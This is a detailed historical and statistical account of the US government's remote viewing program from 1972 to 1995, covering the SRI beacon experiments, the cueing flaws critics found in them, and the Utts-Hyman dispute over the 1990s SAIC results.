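# How the US government's remote viewing program was evaluated and ended, and what it implies for judging AI claims

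## Remote viewing and the agencies that paid for it, 1972 to 1995

Remote viewing is the claimed ability to describe a place, object or person without seeing it or being told about it. From 1972 to 1995, American intelligence agencies paid for laboratory research on it, and from the late 1970s they also employed people to do it against real targets, such as hostages and Soviet military sites. The work went through at least six code names, and the last, Star Gate, is now the usual name for all of it. The AI data-centre venture called Stargate is unrelated. The program closed in 1995, after the American Institutes for Research (AIR), a nonprofit under contract to the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA), advised against any further use of remote viewing in intelligence work.

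The term "remote viewing" dates from the 1970s, but the idea is older. Kress (1977), the CIA officer who had managed the agency's research contract, likened it to clairvoyance in *Parapsychology in Intelligence*, which he wrote for an in-house journal. Puthoff and Targ (1976), the two physicists who held that contract, described people who "perceive and describe remote data not presented to any known sense" in *A Perceptual Channel for Information Transfer over Kilometer Distances*. Later researchers preferred "anomalous cognition", a more neutral term that also covers telepathy and knowledge of the future.

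### A session from start to finish

In the sessions of the early 1970s, a person called the beacon travelled to an outdoor site, such as a swimming pool, while the viewer stayed behind and tried to describe the site. By the 1990s, photographs had largely replaced these trips. *An Evaluation of Remote Viewing* (Mumford, Rose and Goslin, 1995), the AIR review, covers both versions.

A random procedure picks a target photograph from a pool, usually of *National Geographic* pictures. The viewer may be on the other side of the country and must have no contact with anyone who knows which picture it is. Sometimes a second person, the sender, looks at the target during the session. The viewer says, writes and sketches whatever comes to mind, and a monitor who also doesn't know the target may ask questions. Staff secure the notes and drawings before judging begins. A judge who doesn't know the target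 then compares them with five photographs, the target and four decoys, and ranks the photographs from 1 (the closest match) to 5 (the poorest). The session counts as a hit if the target ranks first. The viewer usually sees the target at the end.

The statistics depend on how the target was picked, because nobody can define a "random" description. Jessica Utts, a statistician at the University of California, Davis, wrote one of the two expert assessments in the AIR review. She explains that if each of the five photographs was equally likely to be the target, luck alone would rank the target first in one session out of five, whatever the viewer said. Over a long series, the average rank would settle near 3. An average well below 3 needs an explanation other than luck, but that could be a flaw in the procedure as easily as a psychic sense.

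A mostly wrong description can also count as a hit. A viewer who mentions water and is wrong about everything else can score one if the target is the only photograph in the set with water in it, and that hit counts the same as one from a viewer who draws the target almost perfectly.

For intelligence work, an agency sent in a tasking, a request for information about a target, such as where a hostage was or what went on inside a building. The viewers' unit ran several viewings, summarized them in a report of three or four pages and sent it back. The viewer often began with only map coordinates, a method that the Federation of American Scientists' *STAR GATE*, a short history of the program, traces to the California laboratory. Joe McMoneagle, an Army officer who worked as a viewer, told ABC News' *Transcript from Nightline* (1995) that he usually sat in a dimly lit room, empty except perhaps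 for a desk or a table. These sessions had no decoys and no judge, so the reports could not be compared with a chance level. Customers decided for themselves how much value a report had, and the program began asking them for formal scores only in 1994.

### Sponsors, contractors and code names

In August 1972 the CIA's Office of Technical Service paid $874 for a few days' demonstration at the Stanford Research Institute (SRI), a contract laboratory in Menlo Park, California. Two laser physicists there, Russell Targ and Harold Puthoff, thought they had found a man with psychic powers. The visitors were startled by what they saw, according to Kress. The CIA followed with a $2,500 work order, a $50,000 contract in October, and, in February 1974, a larger program funded jointly by two of its offices. The purpose was to find out whether such phenomena "might have any utility for intelligence collection",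 according to the declassified record quoted in Puthoff (1996), *CIA-Initiated Remote Viewing Program at Stanford Research Institute*.

The start and end dates of the CIA period are slightly uncertain. The Federation of American Scientists says the agency funded a project called Scanate from 1970, but Kress, who had the files, puts the first payment in 1972, as does the AIR review. The review gives 1977 as the end. Kress reports only modest interest after July 1975, and his account of the last two years includes briefings and a study of Soviet work but no new experiments.

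The fullest chronology of the military's involvement is *Senate Appropriations Committee Congressionally Directed Action*, which the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), the Pentagon's own intelligence service, prepared early in 1995 to answer senators. Between 1975 and 1979 the Navy, the Air Force and several Army offices each experimented with claimed psychic abilities. One Army office had SRI's viewers describe daily field exercises. Another paid SRI to test whether people could disturb sensitive electronic equipment by thought alone, which is psychokinesis, a separate claim from remote viewing. The Army Intelligence and Security Command set up its own unit, the group at Fort Meade, Maryland. Its first members trained at SRI, and it lasted until 1995 under various sponsors.

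DIA and the Army command ran a joint program from fiscal year 1981, and DIA took the project over in January 1985. The Army's medical research budget funded the research for the next five fiscal years, and the work stayed at SRI. On 31 January 1991, after Congress had told DIA to start a new program, the project became Star Gate and moved to a less restrictive level of secrecy. By July, Science Applications International Corporation (SAIC), a large defence contractor, held the research contract. Edwin May, a physicist who had worked on the SRI program since the mid-1970s and directed it from 1986, moved to SAIC with the research. His contract ended on 31 December 1994, and the viewers' work for customers stopped in the spring of 1995.

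| Years | Main sponsor | Who did the work | Code names |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1972–1977 | CIA | SRI | Scanate |
| 1975–1980 | Navy, Air Force, several Army offices | Mainly SRI | Gondola Wish (1977), Grill Flame (from 1978) |
| 1978–1985 | Army Intelligence and Security Command, with DIA from fiscal 1981 | Fort Meade unit; research at SRI | Grill Flame, Center Lane (from 1983) |
| 1985–1990 | DIA, with Army medical research funds | Fort Meade unit; research at SRI | Sun Streak |
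| 1991–1995 | DIA | Fort Meade unit; research at SAIC | Star Gate |

The records don't always match the dates in the table. DIA, for instance, wrote that it took over "Grill Flame" in 1985, two years after the Army is supposed to have retired that name.

The program was small. DIA assigned ten posts to it from fiscal 1980 onwards. The Federation of American Scientists counts about 23 viewers over the whole period, with no more than seven working full time at once, and three were left at the end.

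### What it cost

The usual estimate of the program's cost is about $20 million, a figure already in the press the week the AIR review became public. Ted Koppel, presenting Nightline on 28 November 1995, said $20 million over 20 years, which he called "peanuts" in budgetary terms. He did not say where the number came from. The Los Angeles Times' *A Psychic Power Outage* repeated the sum a few days later, while Time's *The Vision Thing* reported that the $20 million was spent over only ten years.

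The Defense Intelligence Agency's answer to the Senate lists spending by year, which allows a rough check of the total. The agency's own spending for fiscal 1980 to 1995 adds up to about $15.0 million, with a peak of $2.3 million in 1987. A separate list of Army money between 1977 and 1981 adds about $1.6 million, and Time gives $750,000 for the CIA, which brings the total to about $17.4 million. The lists are incomplete, because 1985 and 1990 are blank, the Navy and the Air Force do not appear, and the figures seem to exclude the pay of the ten staff. So $20 million is a reasonable round number for the whole period, and perhaps a low one. Time's ten-year period looks like a mistake, because the DIA figures for the last ten fiscal years add up to $12.1 million.

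I would not lean on any single line of these accounts.

In a 1994 answer to another Senate committee, the Defense Intelligence Agency listed $0 for both 1993 and 1994, but the 1995 version lists $600,000 for 1993 and $500,000 for 1994.

### Three components and two questions

DIA used this money for research, operations and foreign assessment. The research consisted of laboratory studies, intended first to show that remote viewing happens and then to explain and improve it. In operations, DIA used viewers to collect intelligence on foreign targets. Foreign assessment meant studying other countries' work in the same field, especially the Soviet Union's. In fiscal 1992 Congress told DIA to balance the three evenly.

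AIR's 1995 review covered only research and operations. Accounts of the program's end tend not to mention that the review's terms of reference excluded foreign assessment. Monitoring Soviet laboratories might have been worth a few salaries even if remote viewing has never worked, since a rival can spend money and make decisions based on a false belief.

For the two components that AIR examined, the CIA asked separately whether the effect existed and whether it was useful to an intelligence service. The CIA had made the same split in 1974, when the two CIA offices pooled their funds. One paid for basic studies and the other for tests of operational value "without regard to the detailed understanding of paranormal functioning", as Kress put it. He added that the project went ahead on the premise that the phenomena existed.

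The effect could be real and still be useless to an intelligence officer. A hypothetical viewer might score 33 hits in 100 sessions, where luck would give about 20. Luck alone would produce a result that good fewer than two times in a thousand, so a statistician would have good reason to look for another cause. But about two-thirds of the viewer's reports would still point to the wrong picture, and the officer couldn't tell which ones. Utts, who believes the effect is real, told Time that the viewers sometimes seem to be right, but "nobody knows when those times come". The officer's task is also harder than the judge's, because the officer isn't given five photographs and told that one is correct. Mumford and colleagues point out more generally that an effect proven in the laboratory might not occur consistently outside it, or might yield the wrong kind of information.

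A report can also help its reader without anything paranormal behind it. The viewer may reason well from scraps of information, pick up cues from people in the room, or prompt an analyst to look again at a neglected photograph. After a test in the 1970s, one CIA operations officer wrote that "this technique-whatever it is-offers definite operational possibilities". The officer saw a use for the technique without addressing whether it was paranormal. An agency that found such reports useful would still benefit from asking where the information came from, since a good analyst or a leak might supply it more reliably than a psychic.

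Whether remote viewing exists and whether it is useful for intelligence work are separate questions, but evidence on one bears on the other. Mumford and colleagues concede that without clear proof of the effect there may be little reason to worry about applications. Reported successes in the field should be treated with suspicion if the effect has been firmly ruled out, though a long run of specific, checkable successes would be a reason to reopen the question of existence. In 1995 AIR found an unexplained statistical effect in the laboratory but no usable intelligence, which left open whether remote viewing exists and indicated that it was not useful.

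The laboratory experiments are evidence about whether remote viewing exists, but barely about whether it is useful. People have used the famous cases, in which a viewer seems to have described a secret site or found a missing person, to argue for both. The scores that customers gave in 1994 and the interviews that AIR held in the summer of 1995 concern usefulness. Contracts, budgets and letters to and from Congress show who kept funding the program and what those people had been told, but they cannot show whether anyone ever saw a distant place.

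## The first laboratory experiments and their reviewers, 1972 to 1988

For years, the public case that remote viewing exists rested mainly on a few dozen sessions that SRI held in the early 1970s, in which a person called the beacon went to outdoor sites near the laboratory. *Perceptual Augmentation Techniques* (Puthoff and Targ, 1975) described these sessions for the CIA at the end of a one-year contract.

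Six viewers took part. SRI classed three as experienced: Pat Price, the New York artist Ingo Swann and an SRI research analyst. The other three, including the photographer Hella Hammid, were beginners whom SRI had picked as a comparison group. Two CIA employees also tried viewing, partly to look for flaws in the procedure.

An SRI division director, who had no other part in the research, drew up a pool of sites within 30 minutes' drive and kept their names on sealed cards in an office safe. For each session he issued one card at random. Two to four people drove to the site, while the viewer waited at SRI with an experimenter who knew neither the target nor the pool. After half an hour the viewer began to talk into a tape recorder and sketch, usually for 15 minutes. The travellers then came back and took the viewer to the site. At least one session departed from this procedure, because the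 CIA's technical representative went along and chose the target, a tennis court.

A judge, Arthur Hastings, stood at each site in turn and ranked all the transcripts in the series from best match to worst, whereas judges in the later photograph sessions ranked photographs against a transcript. With nine sites, the ranks of the correct transcripts would add up to 9 if every one were ranked first, and to about 45 by chance. The last column of the table shows SRI's figure for the probability that chance alone would produce a sum as low as the one observed.

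| Viewers | Sites | First places | Sum of ranks | Sum expected from luck | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price | 9 | 7 | 16 | 45 | 0.00003 |
| Hammid | 9 | 5 | 13 | 45 | 0.000002 |
| Swann and the SRI analyst | 8 | 3 | 15 | 36 | 0.0004 |
| Two other beginners | 7 | 2 | 20 | 28 | 0.08 |
| Two CIA employees | 5 | 3 | 8 | 15 | 0.017 |

SRI had planned nine sessions for each of the six, but money and time ran short, and the last four viewers had four each.

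Some of the descriptions are striking. Price drew a swimming complex in Palo Alto as a rectangular pool of 60 by 89 feet and a round pool 120 feet across. The real rectangular pool measured 75 by 100 feet, and the round one was 110 feet across. But he mistook the complex for a water filtration plant and added storage tanks that weren't there.

Hammid, who was supposed to be a control, had the best score. Puthoff and Targ suggested that remote viewing might be a common but mostly dormant ability. A leak in the procedure would produce the same pattern, because it would raise the scores of a beginner's transcripts as much as an expert's. Readers of their 1976 paper had little information for deciding between these explanations. Harmon, in *Comments on "A Perceptual Channel for Information Transfer over Kilometer Distances"*, counted three-quarters of a page on protocols and controls in the 26-page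 paper.

### Clues in the transcripts

David Marks and Richard Kammann, two psychologists in New Zealand, ran the experiment themselves and reported in *Information transmission in remote viewing experiments* (1978) that their results did not support SRI's conclusions. Marks had found the sessions compelling and occasionally eerie at the time, but his judges could not match the transcripts to the sites. In *Remote Viewing Revisited* (1982), Marks describes what the two found when they investigated why their results differed from SRI's.

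Puthoff and Targ would not send Marks their transcripts, but Hastings lent him all nine from Price's series and showed him six of Hammid's. The transcripts contained many details unrelated to the sites, such as dates, times of day and mentions of earlier trips. In one of Price's sessions Targ remarks that there is "nothing like having 3 successes behind you", which makes that session the fourth. SRI had given Hastings a list of the sites in the order they were visited, and the fourth was the Redwood City marina. A judge could therefore have matched that transcript to the marina without using Price's description of the site.

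Puthoff wrote to Marks in July 1978 that the judges had not known the order in which the targets were used. In August 1980 he conceded that, because of an error, the judge for Price's series had received the target list in that order.

Marks then tested how well judges could match transcripts to sites using only the clues. He gave people in New Zealand, about 12,000 km from the sites, the stray remarks and the list of sites but none of the descriptions. They matched Price's transcripts as accurately as Hastings had. For Hammid's six transcripts, in which Marks counted 24 clues, three such judges reached rank sums of 10, 8 and 8, compared with 21 expected by chance. Hastings had scored 9 on the same six sites, though the comparison slightly disadvantages him because he had nine transcripts to choose from at each site and the New Zealanders had six.

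One of those judges recorded assigning a transcript to the church because Hammid had complained during the session that Targ kissed her goodbye with the words "I'll see you in church". Targ had gone to a merry-go-round. The judge mixed up those two sites and got the other four right.

This does not prove that Hastings relied on clues. He told SRI that he had compared each transcript with every site, element by element. But he also wrote that a transcript often seemed to fit several places, since "looking out over a long distance" suits a radio telescope on a hill, a tower and a jetty equally well. A stray date could then decide the match, perhaps without the judge noticing. When people who have seen no descriptions can do as well as a judge who has seen them all, a high score is not evidence that the descriptions contained any information. This is true even though the scores were far from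 chance, a point Targ (2019) was still making four decades later in *What Do We Know about Psi?*

### Travel times and ranks

The length of a drive can also hint at a site's location. If the session starts when the beacon arrives, a viewer who has waited only five minutes knows that the site isn't on the far side of the bay. SRI prevented this by allowing 30 minutes for every trip, even to a bicycle shed about 100 metres away.

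The judge could still infer timing from the transcripts. Two of Hammid's sessions took place on the morning of 11 October 1974, and in the later transcript somebody gave the time as a quarter to twelve and said this was the second experiment of the morning. One New Zealand judge inferred that the beacon had gone straight from one site to the other, and looked on SRI's map for two sites close together. The pumpkin patch and the railway bridge fitted well. In a later session Hammid mentioned having seen "the pumpkin field", which confirmed the match. She had seen it because SRI took its viewers to each site after the session. Those visits also let a viewer avoid describing the same sort of place twice.

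SRI also made a mistake in calculating the probabilities in the table, because it treated the rankings at different sites as independent. Nine ranks from 1 to 9 can combine in 387,420,489 ways, of which 11,440 add up to 16 or less, which gives the probability of 0.00003 for Price. But a judge who knows that each transcript belongs to only one site will hesitate to rank the same transcript first at two sites, so a single confident match makes the remaining ones easier.

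Price's seven first places show the size of the error. If the judge chose afresh at every site, the chance of getting seven or more by luck would be about six in a million. If the judge never ranked the same transcript first at two sites, there would be 362,880 ways to pair the nine transcripts with the nine sites, and 37 of those would get at least seven right, or about one in 10,000. Ignoring the judge's reluctance to repeat a first choice therefore makes the result look about 17 times less likely than it was. One in 10,000 is still far beyond ordinary luck, so this error exaggerated Price's result but could not have produced it, though the clues could have.

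### SRI's replies and the re-judging

Puthoff and Targ responded mainly by having the transcripts judged again with the clues removed. They described the new judging in *Information Transmission in Remote Viewing Experiments* (Puthoff and Targ, 1979), which they submitted to *Nature* with a companion letter from Charles Tart, the psychologist at the University of California, Davis, who had organized the judging. Tart cut every phrase from Price's nine transcripts that might reveal the order of the sessions or refer to another session. He shuffled the transcripts and the sites separately. A new judge then visited each site and scored all nine transcripts against it from 0 to 100.

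She gave the highest score to the correct transcript at seven of the nine sites. The correct transcripts for the marina, the radio telescope, the nature reserve and a crafts plaza each scored 100. The one for the swimming pools, which Puthoff and Targ cite in the same paper as an example of Price's accuracy, scored only 20. At the church, she gave 80 points to the wrong transcript. Puthoff and Targ calculated the odds of getting seven correct matches by chance with the stricter method, which accounts for the judge's choices depending on each other, and still got about one in 10,000.

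That reply seems weaker because Marks and Kammann had also tried removing the clues, and their two judges did no better than chance with five of Price's transcripts. But five is a small number, and Tart suspected that the judges had lacked either skill or motivation. To avoid the same problem, he had tested two candidate judges on five edited transcripts from another SRI series, and he chose the one who matched all five over the one who matched only one. Such screening is fair in principle, because even a gifted judge cannot find information that isn't there. If any clues had survived the editing, though, the test would have favoured the candidate who was better at spotting them.

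Outsiders could not check the editing until the transcripts became available in July 1985. Marks and Christopher Scott reported in 1986 that they still contained clues. Price's series therefore never had the full re-judging it needed, with transcripts that both sides accepted as free of clues.

Puthoff and Targ also argued that the criticism did not apply to their later work, including Hammid's series, because they had put the site lists in random order and checked the transcripts for clues. But Hastings told Marks that he had received three listings of Hammid's sites. One was in random order, another was a stack of pages in nearly the order of the visits (a correlation of 0.83), and the third was the map. The 24 clues Marks counted came from this series, whose transcripts Puthoff and Targ said they had checked.

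Marks had to withdraw one charge. He and Kammann had mistakenly inferred that SRI selected Hammid's nine sessions from a longer series.

Other laboratories also reported successes, which Puthoff and Targ cited in their defence. Marks found faults in each. In an experiment by Vallee, Hastings and Askevold, published in 1976, volunteers at computer terminals across North America tried to describe a hidden mineral, one of ten. Judges matched 8 of 33 descriptions correctly, compared with 3.3 expected by chance. But the volunteers tended to describe something like opal or salt whatever the target was, and five of the eight correct matches came when the target was one of those two. For the other eight minerals, judges matched 3 of 23 descriptions correctly, which is close to chance.

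Marks concluded that well-controlled experiments never find the effect. But he knew the results when he judged which experiments were good, which makes such a sweeping conclusion hard to accept. When Schlitz and Gruber reported a strong result in 1980, with a beacon in Rome and a viewer in Detroit, he could not show that any information had leaked. He could only list details missing from their paper, such as whether the drawings were dated. However, the supporters' list of replications included some weak experiments. In 1996 Puthoff counted a long series from Princeton as a replication, although Utts, who accepts the effect, had co-written a critique in 1992 that placed the Princeton work among the poorest ESP experiments in many years.

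### Reviewers for the government

The Pentagon's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA), which funds speculative technology, had looked into SRI's work early on. According to Weinberger's *The Bunny, the Witch, and the War Room*, the ARPA psychologist George Lawrence visited in December 1972 with Ray Hyman, a psychologist and amateur magician, and Robert Van de Castle, a dream researcher who believed in psychic premonitions. They came to see Uri Geller, an Israeli entertainer who said he could bend spoons with his mind and read thoughts. Puthoff and Targ offered an informal demonstration but would not let the visitors watch their controlled experiments.

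Geller covered his eyes while Lawrence wrote down a number, but Hyman, sitting to one side, saw Geller peek at the movement of Lawrence's hand. Geller then reproduced a cartoon that Van de Castle had copied from a magazine. Van de Castle was the only other person in the room, and Geller had told him to keep his eyes shut. After Geller moved a compass needle five degrees, Lawrence moved it 45 by stamping his foot. Lawrence later told CIA officials that they had been wasting their money, and ARPA never funded a psychic program.

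The visitors could judge how carefully Puthoff and Targ watched a performer, and Hyman's assessment was scathing. The visit provides little evidence about the beacon sessions, which involved other people and a different procedure.

The CIA's *Review of Perceptual Augmentation Techniques* (1975) cautioned that the design of the beacon sessions might not keep critics from finding flaws. The reviewer worked from three progress reports, without seeing the original transcripts or interviewing the researchers. Some of the results seemed impressive, but the reviewer could not tell whether Price already knew the sites, and wondered how many features of a nature reserve or a drive-in cinema a description had to get right to count as a match. In 1978, Marks and Kammann published the flaws they had found.

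The best-known outside review, *Enhancing Human Performance*, appeared in 1988. The National Research Council, the advisory arm of the National Academies, produced it for the Army Research Institute, which studies training and performance. The institute had asked the council to assess unconventional ways of improving human performance, from learning during sleep to psychic abilities. Hyman led the part of the study on psychic claims, which covered remote viewing, attempts to influence random number generators, and Ganzfeld experiments, in which a person surrounded by uniform light and noise tries to describe a picture that someone elsewhere is looking at. Committee members also visited a parapsychology laboratory.

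The committee found no scientific justification in 130 years of research for believing that psychic phenomena exist. It concluded that 15 years of work on remote viewing had produced only one possibly successful experiment without serious flaws, and that this experiment provided only marginal evidence. The committee attributed the method's reputation to exaggerated claims about the early experiments and to people's tendency to feel that a description matches the site when they compare the two. Marks had felt this in his own sessions, before the judging showed that the results were no better than chance.

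The Army institute had also commissioned a survey of the field from John Palmer, a parapsychologist at the University of Utrecht, *An Evaluative Report on the Current Status of Parapsychology* (Palmer, 1986). Palmer replied to the committee with Utts and Charles Honorton, a leading Ganzfeld researcher. They complained that Hyman and James Alcock, the psychologist who wrote the committee's background paper on the subject, were both established critics, and that nobody with the opposite view had a comparable role. They also reported that the committee's chairman had asked another consultant, the Harvard psychologist Robert Rosenthal, to withdraw a favourable assessment of the Ganzfeld work. That is a serious complaint about the committee's conduct, but it does little to support remote viewing, because Rosenthal's assessment concerned a different kind of experiment and Hammid's transcripts contained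 the dates regardless of who pointed them out.

For the program itself, it mattered more that the committee had seen so little of the work. The committee considered only unclassified research up to 1986, and much of SRI's work was secret by then. Puthoff writes that the clients' names and most of the tasking for nearly all his later projects were still classified in 1996. The committee could not examine what the viewers at Fort Meade had produced for their customers, or the newer experiments funded by the Army's medical research budget.

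This did not affect the committee's verdict on the published experiments, but anyone with a clearance could reply that the better evidence was classified, and no outsider could check. The government kept funding the program after 1988. Hyman and Utts, who had disagreed about the committee's report, did not get to examine the classified experiments until 1995, when AIR hired them as its two experts.

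## The experiments of the 1990s: what Utts and Hyman agreed on and disputed

Utts and Hyman concentrated on ten experiments that Edwin May's team ran at SAIC between 1992 and 1994. They had the details of all ten, which they lacked for the SRI work, and they could ask May about anything missing from the written reports. In *An Assessment of the Evidence for Psychic Functioning*, Utts (1996) concluded that, by the standards of any other science, "psychic functioning has been well established". In *Evaluation of Program on Anomalous Mental Phenomena*, Hyman (1995) agreed that luck could not account for the results, but he rejected her conclusion even though he admitted that he could not name a flaw that explained them.

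The ten experiments were the laboratory's complete output, including its failures. May (1995) noted in *Project Evaluation* that in June 1995 he had also received a request for the ten reports that made the "best case" for remote viewing. A list chosen that way would make almost any effect look stronger than it was. The figures below come from the complete list.

### The SAIC experiments

Six of the ten experiments tested remote viewing. Most sessions followed the usual procedure of the 1990s, with a pool of 100 *National Geographic* photographs and a judge who ranked the target among four decoys. Experiments 1 and 10 also used short video clips as targets. Utts gives these results:

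| Experiment | What the team wanted to find out | Sessions | Effect size | Probability from luck alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Whether a sender helps, and whether video clips work better than photographs | 200 | 0.124 | 0.040 |
| 4 | Whether viewers can receive a coded message | 40 | −0.067 | 0.664 |
| 5 | Whether three beginners can do ordinary remote viewing | 24 | 0.088 | 0.333 |
| 6 | Whether it works in lucid dreams, in which people know they are dreaming | 21 | 0.368 | 0.046 |
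| 9 | Whether brain waves change when the target appears on a distant screen | 70 | 0.303 | 0.006 |
| 10 | Whether video clips work if their subjects are less varied | 90 | 0.550 | 0.00000009 |

Five experienced viewers provided at least 384 of the 445 sessions, and three of the five had been among SRI's best.

Some experiments had weaker controls than others. In Experiment 6 the viewers took the targets home in sealed envelopes and put them by the bed. Hidden threads would have revealed tampering, and the team found no sign of it. In Experiment 9 the number of sessions depended on when each viewer was available, so the three viewers did 18, 24 and 28. Utts calls this poor practice, because a team that can stop whenever it likes might stop while the score is high, but she doesn't think it explains the result.

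The other four experiments tested different claims. Two used brain recordings and found nothing, though in one the team realised too late that background noise would have hidden any signal. In Experiment 7, people's skin responses were somewhat stronger while somebody in a distant room watched them on a monitor. In Experiment 2, three people guessed repeatedly whether a computer had picked 0 or 1, until one answer clearly led. One person got 76 of 100 answers right, but this took 21,337 guesses, of which only 51.6 percent were correct. The other two did no better than chance.

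Hyman thought the sponsors had asked too much of the laboratory. May had to add questions to suit them, so the team rarely followed up any single finding long enough to establish it.

### From ranks to an effect size

Luck alone makes all five ranks equally likely, with an average of 3. The ranks lie 2, 1, 0, 1 and 2 places from that average. The squares of those distances are 4, 1, 0, 1 and 4, with a mean of 2, and the square root of 2, about 1.41, is the standard deviation of a single session. Utts therefore uses this formula:

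effect size = (3 − average rank) ÷ 1.41

Chance gives an effect size of 0. The maximum is 1.41, which requires the target to rank first in every session. By convention, social scientists call 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large, and these correspond to average ranks of 2.72, 2.29 and 1.87.

When each experiment counts in proportion to its number of sessions, the six come to 0.230, the figure Utts gives for all 445 SAIC sessions together. That corresponds to an average rank of about 2.67. (The conversion is slightly rough, because Experiment 4 offered the judge four choices instead of five.)

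A shift of a third of a place would be hard to distinguish from chance over ten sessions, but chance variation shrinks as a series grows. The standard error of the effect size is 1 divided by the square root of the number of sessions, which is about 0.047 for 445 sessions. An effect of 0.230 is about 4.9 times the standard error, and chance alone would produce an effect at least that large less than once in a million such series.

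Utts gives an effect size of 0.209 for remote viewing at SRI over 770 sessions, which is 5.8 standard errors from chance. The SRI result is further from chance but weaker as evidence, because it covers all of SRI's remote viewing, including the years of the leaky transcripts. The session count is also a little uncertain, since Utts puts the number of laboratory viewings at just over 1,000 in her overview of SRI's work from 1973 to 1988.

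The SAIC total depends heavily on Experiment 10, which supplied a fifth of the sessions and nearly half of the effect. The other 355 sessions have an effect size of 0.150. Chance would produce an effect that large about once in 400 series, which is still unusual, but much less so than one in a million.

### Why the average cannot identify a cause

Because the targets were chosen at random, a result this far from chance means that information about them got into the rankings. The average would look the same however that information got there.

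Suppose the target is certain to rank first in some sessions and gets a random rank in the rest. Each session with a certain first place improves the expected rank by two places, from 3 to 1. To move the average by a third of a place, about one session in six has to be of this kind, or roughly 73 of the 445.

The viewer might have been psychic in those 73 sessions and seen nothing in the rest, or the viewer might never have seen anything while the judge somehow picked the right answer in 73 sessions and guessed in the others. In both cases the average rank is about 2.67, the effect size is 0.230 and the target ranks first in about 33 sessions out of 100, so a statistician who had only the scores could not tell which had happened.

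Every session might also have contained a little information. If the target's chance of ranking first rose from 20 percent to 26.5 percent, with smaller changes at the other ranks, the average would again be about 2.67. A complete list of the ranks could distinguish this pattern from the one-in-six pattern, which would produce more first places. But the list could not show whether the viewer was psychic or the judge had been tipped off. Testing that requires changing the procedure, for instance by using a judge who never meets the staff.

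### Utts's case

Utts thought she could rule out the tipped-off judge, and every other flaw, by looking at the pattern of results across experiments. She argued that the effect was too large to be luck, recurred at a similar size in other laboratories, and survived stricter controls, and that no ordinary explanation fit all of this. She therefore wrote that more experiments designed only to offer proof would waste resources, and that scientists should instead find out how the ability works.

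Utts also drew on more than the SAIC sessions. An analysis of SRI's work that she had written with May and others covered 154 experiments and about 26,000 trials, and put the probability of getting such results by luck below one in 10^20. Hyman dismissed this figure too quickly. Hyman (1995) wrote in *Preliminary Evaluation of SRI/SAIC Anomalous Mental Phenomena Program* that the vast majority of those trials came from the old beacon sessions, with their known flaws. But Utts counts almost 20,000 of them as forced-choice trials, in which people picked from a few known options, so the beacon sessions can only have been a small part. She concedes that some of the earlier work had methodological problems.

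The evidence for a recurring effect came partly from individual viewers. Viewer 009 had an effect size of 0.363 in 40 late sessions at SRI and 0.35 at SAIC. Viewer 372 had 0.34 at SAIC, close to the 0.385 that SRI's six best viewers had as a group. Another of the six, viewer 131, had only 0.141, though over 40 sessions a drop of that size could easily be due to chance.

Other laboratories had not done sound remote viewing experiments, so Utts looked for outside support in Ganzfeld experiments, in which the person describing a hidden picture usually picks it from four choices and would be right 25 percent of the time by luck. Laboratories in Princeton, Amsterdam, Edinburgh and North Carolina had reported 217 hits in 650 sessions, or 33 percent. Their effect sizes ranged from 0.167 to 0.261, and SAIC's was 0.230. Utts argued that if flaws were responsible, each type of experiment would need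 a different flaw, and all of them would have to produce effects of about the same size.

Utts drew up eight conditions for the controls. They required, among other things, that nobody who knew the target have contact with the viewer until the response was safely stored, or with the judge until the judging was over. The judge had to work from a duplicate set of photographs, so that fingerprints could not reveal which one was used in the session. The team had to fix the number of sessions and the statistical test in advance. Utts checked Experiment 1, the only experiment she assessed in this detail, against all eight conditions and found it satisfactory.

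Utts also used Experiment 1 to argue against hidden flaws. The effect size was 0.248 for photographs and exactly zero for video clips, although the procedures were almost identical and a random draw decided which type of target each session used. To explain this difference, a leak would have had to help with the photographs but not with the clips.

That argument depends on a clear difference between the results for the two kinds of target. Utts's own report gives a probability of 0.08 for that difference, which is above the usual threshold of 0.05, so the difference could be luck. A small leak that affected both kinds equally might have produced the same figures.

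### Hyman's objections

Hyman granted that the SAIC experiments were free of the obvious flaws of earlier experiments, and that neither selective reporting nor misuse of statistics seemed to explain the results. He even said that the case for psychic functioning "seems better than it ever has been".

Hyman denied that a result with no known ordinary explanation must have a psychic one. The experimenters had no direct sign of remote viewing. They inferred it from the results that remained after they ruled out chance and every flaw they could think of, so the inference could be wrong if they had missed a flaw.

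The history of the field gave Hyman reasons to distrust such lists. The founders of the Society for Psychical Research, set up in London in 1882, could think of no trick that would explain the telepathy experiments of Smith and Blackburn until Blackburn confessed and described how they had done it. Later, critics who suspected the British researcher Samuel Soal of faking his telepathy results could only suggest elaborate plots involving several people. Betty Markwick, herself a parapsychologist, then discovered by luck that Soal had used a simple method he could carry out alone. Hyman was arguing that a clever critic's failure to find a fault is weak evidence that there is none. He did not accuse May's team of fraud.

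Hyman mentions a more ordinary example from the program itself in his preliminary evaluation. The team repeated a Chinese experiment on the production of photons and got the same result. It then tried again more carefully, failed, and concluded that the Chinese result was an artefact. This speaks well of the team, but it also raises the question of whether the remote viewing results would have held up in a second, more careful attempt.

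One could use this argument against any experiment, as Hyman knew, because no amount of care can rule out a flaw that nobody has thought of. But he said he wanted to see similar results with new viewers, new targets and several independent judges, and then in other laboratories, some of them run by people outside parapsychology. SAIC's work had been secret until shortly before the review, so other laboratories had had no chance to repeat it, and few outsiders had been able to criticise it.

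The demand was reasonable. If the true effect size is 0.230, a series of 40 sessions will fall short of the conventional threshold for statistical significance more often than not, while a series of about 200 would detect the effect 95 times out of 100. Experiment 1 was about that size, so a competent laboratory could have run a decisive test with roughly the effort SAIC had already spent on one experiment.

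#### Similar averages, different patterns

Hyman was not impressed by the agreement between laboratories either, because an average effect size depends on how much data each experimenter contributes. In the original collection of Ganzfeld studies, one experimenter supplied almost half of the data, and another found only negative effects. If the second experimenter had run more sessions, the average would have been lower.

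SAIC's own results show the same problem. Experiment 10 used four of the five viewers from Experiment 1 but found an effect more than four times as large. A gap that wide would occur by chance less than once in a thousand times. The overall effect of 0.230 lies between two very different results, and more sessions of either kind would have moved it away from the Ganzfeld figures it seemed to match.

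May's team suspected that part of the gap arose because the clips in Experiment 1 had been too varied for viewers to tell a real impression from their own imagination, so it chose a narrower set for Experiment 10. The result for clips then rose from zero to 0.550, as the team had hoped. But the result for photographs also rose, from 0.248 to 0.550, which the theory did not predict, though that rise on its own might be luck. The team had also changed where the viewers worked. In Experiment 1 they had worked from home, mostly thousands of kilometres from the judge, and in Experiment 10 they all worked at SAIC in California.

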